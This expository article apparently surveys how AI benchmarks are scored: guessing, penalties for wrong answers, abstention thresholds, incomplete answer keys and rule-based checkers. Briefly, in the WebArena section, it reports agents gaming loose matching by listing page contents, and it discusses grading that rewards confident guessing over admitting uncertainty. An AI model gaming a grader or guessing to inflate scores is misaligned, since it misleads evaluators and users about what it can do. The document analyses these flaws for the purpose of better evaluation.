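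If all those flags were right, a model that knew the answers but chose at random whenever two options were correct would lose credit on 11% of MMLU-Pro's items and 5% of MMLU's. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. If the models guessed blindly at whatever they couldn't solve, moving from four options to ten would by itself lower a score of 79% only to about 75%. Harder questions, more tempting distractors and faulty items account for the other 12 points, in unknown proportions.

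Other repairs had similar side effects. GoldenSwag cut the share of HellaSwag items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a list of the faults in TruthfulQA items and asked it to fix them, the share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new fault.

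These percentages are rough because the best single judge of writing faults agreed only moderately with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the faults do seem to affect results. Dropping every item with two or more faults moved some of the ten models by two places in the ranking, a larger change than dropping the same number of items at random produced.

### "None of the above"

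In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) use a program that removes one option at random from each item and adds "None of the above" at the end, so nobody has to write new distractors. If the program removes the correct option, "None of the above" becomes the correct answer. This happens a quarter of the time on a four-option test, so a blind guesser still scores 25%, as does one that always picks "None of the above".

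The change instead affects models that choose the most plausible option on the list without checking whether it is right. Across seven benchmarks, the scores of 18 open models fell by 7.2 to 19.7 points, with an average drop of about 12. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on the original tests, close to the 76.8% of Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger, but trailed it by 12 points on the altered tests.

Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 74.7% to 54.9% is about what we would expect if it never chose "None of the above". A model that solves 75% of a four-option test but never picks that option gets credit only when the correct answer is still listed, which is three-quarters of the time, so it scores about 56%. The scores don't show whether the model failed to notice that the right answer was missing or was just biased against the phrase. Elhady and colleagues cite research showing that students also tend to avoid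 the option when it is correct.

Reasoning before answering helped some models much more than others. On MMLU and its two revisions, the drop with reasoning was 1.4 points for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and 3.9 for GPT-4o, but 8.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 14.6 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

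The method fails on items that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. When the program removes the best answer, the second best becomes the right choice, but "None of the above" is wrongly marked as correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these items and left them unchanged. These items made up about 20% of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, and less than 5% of the other benchmarks.

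A model can still use clues in the wording of the correct option when that option is listed. It can also work backwards on every item, because if it tries each listed number in an equation and none fits, it can safely answer "None of the above".

### Judging every option separately

Another design presents the options one at a time. The model must label each as a correct or incorrect answer to the question, and it gets credit for the item only if every label is right. A model that picks each label at random passes a four-option item one time in 16 and a ten-option item about one time in 1,000.

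When exactly one of four options is correct, a model that guesses on each option separately can do better than coin-flipping by answering "true" only a quarter of the time. Its pass rate is then (1/4) × (3/4)³, or 10.5%. If the options are shown together, it can mark one true and the rest false, which brings its pass rate back to 25%. Designers can prevent both tactics by varying the number of correct options from none to four, so that all 16 patterns of true and false are equally common. No guessing strategy then passes more than one item in 16 on average.

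Evaluators must score each item as a whole. If they scored each verdict separately, a model that always answered "false" would get 75% on an ordinary four-option test and 90% on a ten-option one.

A model that judges each option without seeing the others can't use clues that depend on comparison, such as which option is the odd one out or which is nearest to a number it has miscalculated. It can still reject statements that are false whatever the question, pick up on wording within an option that hints at whether it is correct, or test a number by substituting it into an equation. The design also needs distractors that are plainly false. Elhady and colleagues found a second acceptable answer in about a fifth of MMLU items. Those items would be unfair in this format, because a model could reasonably call both answers correct.

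### Credit only if the answer survives every rotation

Evaluators can also show the same item several times, rotating the options so that the correct one appears once under each letter, and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance (0.4%) of getting credit. A model that always picks the same letter is right in exactly one rotation and gets no credit, whereas it could be right every time if the order stayed fixed.

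Rotation doesn't affect guesses based on the content of the options. A model that always chooses the longest option makes the same choice in every order. The table gives expected scores on a balanced four-option test for guessers that can't solve any items. The last column assumes a clue that points to the correct option half the time.

| Design | Independent random guesses | Always the same letter | Always following the clue |
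|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| "None of the above" replaces a random option | 25% | 25% | about 38% |
| Right in two orders, with every option moved | 6.3% | 0% | 50% |
| Right in all four rotations | 0.4% | 0% | 50% |

Requiring several correct responses also raises the false-negative rate. If a model knows the answer but still errs on 5% of attempts, independently each time, it passes all four rotations on only 81% of the items it can solve. With ten options and ten rotations, it passes on 60%. Using just two orders keeps 90% of those items and still catches a model that always picks the same letter, with half as many runs as four rotations. The strict version is a better measure of reliability than of knowledge, so its score isn't directly comparable to ordinary accuracy.

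### Penalties for wrong answers

Penalties don't make lucky guesses rarer. They make guessing unprofitable on average, provided that the model may decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is more than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

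On a question with k options, the classroom penalty of 1/(k − 1) point per wrong answer makes guessing break even when the chance of being right is 1/k, so any partial knowledge makes guessing worthwhile. A test-taker who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of being right and an expected gain of 1/3 − (2/3)(1/3) = 1/9 of a point. After ruling out two options, the expected gain is 1/3 of a point.

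To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the designer sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Answering pays above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Blind guess among four options | Points lost when the grader rejects a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | −2.75 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.5 | 10 |

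The last column matters for tests with free answers, where heavy penalties require a very accurate grader. When a grader rejects a correct response, the model loses the point it earned and also receives the penalty. If the grader rejects 10% of correct responses, a model facing the 90% threshold can't expect to gain by answering, even when it is certain.

If every model answers every item, a penalty for wrong answers leaves the ranking unchanged, just as the correction for chance does. The penalty can change the ranking only if models differ in when they decline to answer.

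### Marks for confidence and other scoring rules

Confidence-based marking asks for an answer and a confidence level. Low confidence earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, medium earns 2 or loses 2, and high earns 3 or loses 6. The expected marks are

- low: p
- medium: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- high: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Medium has a higher expected score than low when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3. High has a higher expected score than medium when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 4/5. A model that is right 70% of the time on every item would average 0.8 points by always choosing medium, 0.7 with low and 0.3 with high. A blind guesser among four options does best with low, averaging 0.25 of a possible 3 points. Guessing still raises scores under this rule, but by much less than on an ordinary test.

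*Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) tested this rule and five others on 31 models, using 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model was told the scoring rules. In elimination scoring, a model lists options as wrong. Its score is the share of wrong options it lists, or zero if it lists the correct answer. In answer-until-correct scoring, a model tries again after each mistake and earns less each time. The last column below gives the correlation between each rule's ranking of the models and their ranking by plain accuracy on ARC.

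| Scoring rule | Best blind result, four options | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Negative marking, −1/(k − 1) | 0 | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.25 of 3 points | 0.95 |
| A probability for each option | squared error of 0.75 (best 0, worst 2) | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Elimination | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalties | 0 | 0.80 |

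Negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the prompt did. The models rarely declined to answer on ARC and MMLU, so the penalty could hardly change the order. Confidence marks have the same limitation. If every model gives "high" as its confidence on every item, its average mark is 9p − 6, where p is the share of items it answers correctly, and the ranking is the same as ranking by accuracy.

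Elimination and answer-until-correct changed the ranking more, but neither discourages guessing well. A model that crosses out two of four options at random keeps the correct one half the time and then earns two thirds of a point, so it averages 0.33, compared with 0.25 on an ordinary test. Under answer-until-correct, a model that guesses blindly without repeating an option is equally likely to succeed on any try and averages half marks. These rules reward partial knowledge and the ability to revise an answer, and their raw scores need a correction for chance even more than accuracy does.

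Some of the changes in the rankings may come from how well models handled the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC items correctly in the ordinary format but earned only 0.142 under elimination, less than it would have earned by crossing out one option at random. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes this to a reluctance to eliminate options. On SuperGPQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.364 in the ordinary format and 0.291 under answer-until-correct, a drop that lack of knowledge can't easily explain because a correct first try earns full marks under both.

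Answer-until-correct usually produced the ranking that agreed best with LLM Arena, a site where users vote between models' replies. However, it raised the median number of input tokens on SuperGPQA from about 1,600 to 45,700.

### The argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

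If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, some answer always has a better expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. If two models know the same facts, one that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than one that admits it is unsure. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, which favours guessing throughout development. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing errors.

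They therefore propose changing the main benchmarks, because adding another specialised test for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer, L = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold for answering. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. Exam boards have long used similar rules. The Indian JEE and older versions of the US SAT, for example, told candidates that they would lose marks for wrong answers.

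*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most questions, got only 20.8% wrong. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

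A second experiment tested whether different rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
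| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers plain accuracy for every model, as expected from the argument. The second column shows that a penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule also raised all four models' scores before the safeguard was added. The small gains in the third column come from a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

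These results support the claim about incentives, but they don't measure how much of the false information in models' answers comes from developers pursuing benchmark scores. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a test without a stated confidence threshold is closer to ordinary use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

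### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A stated penalty works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold for answering. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) put rewards and penalties into multiple-choice prompts, ranging from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If refusing scores 0, answering raises the expected score only above 89% confidence in the first case and above 11% in the second. Even a blind guess among four options raises the expected score in the second case, because it has a 25% chance of being right.

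In all but one case, the four frontier models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models barely used the threshold. The study tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

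The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence can't be the only reason they respond so little to the threshold. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a measure where 1 means switching from abstaining to answering exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Some larger models did much better, including Qwen3-14B at 0.46, but how often they abstained on real questions still barely changed with the threshold.

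A program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon corrected the models' estimated confidence using questions with known answers, then had a program withhold any answer whose corrected confidence was below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this scored better than asking the models to abstain. At 75%, it scored worse when the correction and the test used different sets of trivia questions. An evaluation needs to report whether abstention follows the threshold and how accurate the remaining answers are, as well as how often a model abstains.

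Some evaluators deliberately leave the penalty out of the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products receive only the question, so the test measures how they behave as sold. A product designed to answer at a lower threshold will lose marks even if it estimates its own confidence perfectly.

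AA-Omniscience, a widely reported benchmark introduced by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), penalises wrong answers to its 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model gets 0 if it gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers or answers nothing. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, also publishes a hallucination rate, which is lowest for Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%.

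The penalty makes up only a small part of the company's headline ranking. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. The accuracy score still rewards lucky guesses.

### Short answers from a large range

Removing the answer options makes a blind guess very unlikely to be right if there are enough possible answers. Each answer in the AIME, a US mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A guesser that picks evenly among them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any one problem right, and about a 3% chance of getting at least one right in a set of 30.

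A guesser's chances are better than the size of the answer range suggests, because the answers to real problems aren't spread evenly. The chances depend on how many answers remain plausible once the guesser has read the question. "Find the remainder when N is divided by 1,000" may leave all 1,000 open, but a question asking for a prime below 50 leaves only 15, and the number of solutions to an equation is usually small. A guesser can then beat random choice by always giving the most common answer, as in the early visual benchmarks.

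Under FrontierMath's guidelines, a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing a problem's answer without doing most of the mathematical work. This favours answers that are large numbers or complicated expressions over small integers. The limit applies to a single guess. If an evaluation counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, independent guesses with a 1% chance each would solve about 10% of the problems in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

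A model may also find the right number without proving it is correct. For example, it can compute the first few cases with a program, spot a pattern and extend it. Such an answer depends little on luck. Whether it deserves credit depends on whether the score is meant to measure the ability to find answers or to justify them.

Factual questions with short answers are easier to guess than the number of possible names and dates suggests. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The additional answers were therefore right about 9% of the time, almost as often as a blind guess among ten options. This figure is approximate because the instruction may also have changed some of the model's other answers.

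These guesses probably drew on partial knowledge. A birthday has 365 possible values, but a model that knows roughly when a politician was active can narrow the year of an appointment to a few years. If a question asks who won a prize or designed a building, the most famous person in the field is a good guess whenever the question writer chose a famous answer. Writers can score a guesser that always gives the best-known candidate and replace the questions it gets right. This makes the test harder to guess but shifts it towards obscure facts. The test still needs each question to have only one correct answer, which is harder to guarantee for a name or a date than for a whole number.

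## Why one answer key fails when several answers are right

Removing the multiple-choice options makes lucky guesses rare, but the grader then has to recognise every correct answer a model might write. Exact-match grading accepts only the answers listed in the key. A question can have several correct answers for different reasons, and each reason needs its own remedy.

| Situation | Example | What exact match does | What the grader needs |
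|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in many wordings or notations | The key is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5" | Rejects every form but the one on file | Rules that convert both to the same form |
| A question with several readings | "What is the capital of Georgia?" (Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state) | Credits only the reading the question writer had in mind | A clearer question, or an accepted answer for each reading |
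| Several correct answers, any of which will do | "What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" | Credits only the examples on file | A complete list |
| A complete set in any order | "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0", with the key "2, 3" | Rejects "3, 2" | A comparison that ignores order |
| An object or program that must meet conditions | "Write a quadratic equation with roots 2 and 3" | Rejects nearly all correct answers | A check of the conditions |
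| Work that is better or worse, not right or wrong | "Write a CV for a sales manager" | Rejects practically everything | Graded judgement |

*Normalisation*, which removes superficial differences such as capitalisation, spacing and notation, can match "0.5" to "1/2" but not Tbilisi to Atlanta. A list of accepted answers can include both capitals, and the monopolies too if somebody finds them all. No list can include every correct quadratic equation, because multiplying x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by any number except zero gives another one. A program can instead check the model's equation by substituting 2 and 3 into it.

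Some items fall under more than one heading. Zhu and colleagues describe a task from BIRD, the test of writing database queries, that asks for facts about the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for the smallest, and another returns just one. BIRD compares the queries' outputs, so if there is a tie, it rejects one of these queries even though the question can be read either way.

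### One answer in many notations

The best-known case of lost credit for notation is now history. Until early 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard graded free answers to 1,324 hard problems from MATH in three steps. The grader searched for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", converted the answer into a symbolic expression, and compared that with the key. Correct answers got lost at every step, as Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows with examples:

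- **Finding the answer.** The grader missed answers that models introduced with other words or put in a box, a typesetting command common in mathematical writing.
- **Converting it.** The grader couldn't read "100%", unions of intervals, or some matrices.
- **Comparing it.** The grader treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

Hugging Face then regraded all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with Math-Verify, a program that handles these forms. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and some models rose by nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because they usually boxed their answers. The top 20 on this test changed almost completely.

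In the leaderboard forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed had earlier asked why that model scored so far below its base version. The staff replied that the model didn't end its answers with the expected sentence, although the worked examples in the prompt showed it. The leaderboard presented the score as a measure of mathematics, so a model that solved a problem and boxed the answer should have received credit. One could defend the old grader because following a format is also a skill, and Zhu and colleagues count a breach of the format as a real failure when the user has specified one.

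Better checkers have reduced the problem but not ended it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One widely used checker accepted almost no wrong answers, but the share of correct answers it accepted ranged from 78% on one set of problems to 92% on MATH. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

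*General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers questions from many fields, reports an even lower figure. A checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker did worst on lists and free text, and it accepted a smaller share of answers in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the answers were multiple-choice. No human graded the answers, so some of the disagreement may come from Gemini's errors, but a checker designed for formulas is unlikely to recognize a correct answer written as a phrase.

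Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses in which the model had marked its final answer properly, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The 38.5% figure, the most quoted recent number, is the share of *rejections* that were wrong, not the share of *correct answers* that the checker rejected. If the checker rightly accepted the rest of the roughly one million responses, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The rate would be higher if many responses had no properly marked answer.

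Xu and colleagues found that everyday language in the answer or the key caused the most errors, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. They also note that researchers often drop problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. This keeps the false-negative rate down but limits the test to mathematics problems whose answers are simple expressions.

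Even a checker's settings can change a score. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations of common checkers on more than 27,000 pairs of answers known to be equivalent. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the pairs and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9%. When answers included a unit, a percent sign or the opening words "The answer is", acceptance ranged from 0% to 100% on identical inputs. Xin regards these as undocumented differences in the input each checker is designed to take, not as faults. The pairs were deliberate rewrites, so a model that usually writes answers in the expected form loses much less. But two laboratories that use the same library with different settings could still publish different scores for the same responses.

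Making a checker more lenient with numbers can make it accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the four configurations accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would do. Such a tolerance makes sense for decimals, but for whole numbers it partly undoes the benefit of choosing large answers to prevent guessing, because the checker also accepts the numbers next to the right one.

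### Questions with several readings

Rules for notation can't help when the question itself is ambiguous. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the questions in NQ-Open, a popular set of short factual questions, were ambiguous. The paper introduced a dataset of 14,042 questions for which a model has to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. Ambiguity often arises because the answer changes over time. The correct answer to "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" changes every week, but the key contains only the answer that was right when someone wrote it.

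More recent work suggests that some of these questions aren't ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" meets this definition. "Where is the Colosseum?" doesn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. "How should I organize my desk?" doesn't either, because it has many compatible answers. By this test, 206 questions in the dataset from Min and colleagues have only one reading, though earlier methods had flagged them as ambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and its accepted answers include a peak, a state and a country.

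The two questions need different fixes. The question about Georgia needs wording that specifies which Georgia, while the one about the pine needs to specify how precise the answer should be. Accepting every true answer would make the pine question much easier to guess, since a model that doesn't know where the tree is could still name the right country.

An exact-match grader that accepts both Tbilisi and Atlanta as the capital of Georgia still gives no credit for asking which Georgia the user means, although that may be the most helpful response.

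### Several correct answers, one of them on file

Suppose a question has three equally correct answers but the key contains only one. A model that knows all three and picks evenly among them scores 33% on average, while a model that knows only the listed answer scores 100%. The better-informed model scores lower because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the one the question writer chose.

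More generally, if an item has *m* correct answers, *r* of them are in the answer key, and the model picks among the *m* with equal probability, its expected score on that item is r/m and the false-negative rate is 1 − r/m. Even a small share of items with incomplete keys lowers the highest expected score on the benchmark. If a fifth of the items have three correct answers but only one in the key, a model that always answers correctly will average 0.8 + 0.2/3, or 86.7%.

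If the model chooses its answer independently on each run, it matches the key at least once in five runs on 87% of these items, but in all five on only 0.4%. Requiring several correct runs is a good defence against lucky guesses, but here it penalises a model for varying its correct answers.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing answers to the key. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues did this for 301 questions from NQ-Open in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems, and two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system it came from. The two judges disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, mostly because a question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person settled those cases.

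This kind of pooling completes the key only for the systems that took part. A thirteenth system may give a correct answer that none of the first twelve gave, and it will lose credit that they would have received. New systems are therefore at a disadvantage unless somebody keeps reviewing their rejected answers.

The review also found mistakes in the keys. One key listed "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so systems that correctly answered "Mestizos" got no credit. Another study, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were right, because the keys were incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

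### Sets, constructed objects and matters of quality

When a question asks for a complete set, the grader has to compare the members in any order and decide what to do about partial answers. A common measure is F1, which falls when the response omits correct members and also when it adds wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × (members in both) / (members in the key + members in the response)

For the equation with roots 2 and 3, the response "2" has an F1 of 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 0.67. F1 would be unfair for questions that require only one of several correct answers. If such a question has a key listing three government monopolies, a model that correctly names one gets an F1 of 2 × 1/(3 + 1), or 0.5, even though its answer is fully correct. A benchmark therefore has to record, for each item, whether a response must include all the listed answers or any one of them.

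Even current grading tools such as Math-Verify may misgrade problems with multiple answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). The answer key can also be incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues mention a request for a list of strict nature reserves in the Philippines, for which the key has only six. A model loses credit if it correctly names a seventh.

For an equation, a program or a travel plan, a benchmark can check whether the answer meets the task's conditions instead of comparing it with a stored answer. These checks are sometimes wrong too, for example when hidden tests reject correct code.

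No list of conditions would settle whether a CV is good. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts open questions into two kinds before grading the responses. For factual questions, it extracts key points from a reference answer and checks whether each response contains them. For the rest, a language model ranks the responses using sample answers at five levels of quality. This second kind made up 384 of the 683 questions in one Chinese benchmark that the paper adapted.

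Counting the words a response shares with a reference answer is almost useless for such a mixture. On that benchmark, two standard measures of shared words, BLEU and ROUGE-L, had rank correlations with human judgement of only 0.15 and 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two-part method reached 0.45, much better but still well short of perfect agreement.

### Why the losses don't cancel

Unequal false-negative rates can reverse a ranking. In practice, the further a model's wording is from the key's, the more credit it loses. The 2023 results from Kamalloo and colleagues show how large the difference can be. InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the other three systems in the table looked up passages in Wikipedia. The last column follows from the first two.

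| System | Exact match | Human grading | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

Human graders found InstructGPT without examples and R2-D2 equally accurate, but their exact-match scores differed by 40 points. InstructGPT tended to write long statements, while the answer keys were short phrases. Showing it 64 solved questions raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from learning the format.

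When given examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human grading. Its 2.7-point lead over the next best system is too small to be certain on 301 questions, but the exact-match ranking was clearly wrong. The rank correlation between exact match and human grading was 0.23, so exact match put roughly 25 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also reports that word matching and human grading ranked its five systems differently.

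About half of the rejected correct answers (50.3%) had the same meaning as the key but used different words. Another 20.6% were answers to questions that called for a list, and 15.0% were either more precise or less precise than the key. Normalising the text more thoroughly could therefore have recovered many of the rejected answers, but far from all.

Newer models can still fail exact match completely. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) covers questions whose answers appear in a given passage. One set of human-graded answers from Llama 3.1 70B contained no exact matches, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation between exact match and human judgement. Giving credit for partial word overlap helped only a little. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.451 at the most lenient threshold, compared with 0.653 for the worst language model tested as a grader.

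### Strict and loose matching

Accepting any response that contains the key lets through the correct full sentences that exact match rejects, but also responses that mention the right answer without giving it. One example is a question about the capital of Australia, with the key "Canberra". The last column gives the F1 score for shared words, leaving out "the".

| Response | Should it count? | Exact match | Contains the key | Word overlap (F1) |
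|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| The capital is Canberra | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Sydney, not Canberra | No | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra | No | No | Yes | 0.4 |

Word overlap doesn't solve the problem, because a correct sentence and a flat denial of the right answer both score 0.5.

Searching a response for the key's answer also rewards listing many answers. If each question has ten plausible answers, a model that lists five at random scores 50% on average, and one that lists all ten scores 100%. A model that gives only one answer per question scores about 64% if it can answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest.

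WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, rejected some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that its loose matching checked only whether a response contained the expected answer, so agents could succeed by listing the contents of a page. They estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by up to 5.2%. Part of the overstatement came from a language model that graded some of the answers. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer key was 63 minutes, but the model accepted a response whose two parts added up to 53.

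Where WebArena required an exact match, it had the opposite problem and rejected correct answers that were worded differently. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and repaired the benchmark. It clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the search for matching text with comparisons suited to each type of answer, such as a date or a price. For the one agent tested, false negatives fell by about 11%.

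The repaired benchmark also requires answers in a fixed structure. According to the project page for ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified*, the agent fills in separate fields for the kind of task it performed, the outcome and the data it found. If a task is impossible, the agent must give a specific reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission, whereas the old version accepted a general "N/A". ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely struggle with this format.

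Letting a model reason freely but requiring a fixed structure for its final answer mostly avoids the choice between strict and loose matching. Molfese and colleagues found that even in multiple-choice tests, searching for standard phrases extracts answers more reliably when the prompt sets a format. But a fixed structure doesn't add missing correct answers to the key. A model that enters "US Postal Service" in the right field still gets no credit if the key lists only other monopolies.

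## Checking a solution with a program

Many tasks are hard to solve, but a verifier can easily check whether a response meets the task's conditions. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the result in seconds.

A verifier gives credit to every valid solution, including ones the benchmark's makers never thought of. It also makes lucky guesses rare, as long as valid solutions are a tiny share of the responses a guesser might give. Both advantages depend on the verifier testing all the task's conditions and no others, which is realistic for a mathematical object but much harder for a change to a large piece of software.

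### A matrix with many right answers

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built *MathConstruct*, a benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for an object with certain properties. They chose the problems after reading about 3,500 from 20 competitions. Each problem has a statement containing symbols, a set of parameters to replace the symbols, and a verifier.

One problem asks for an n × n matrix (10 × 10 in the example) with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of matrices that add up to it, when each is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

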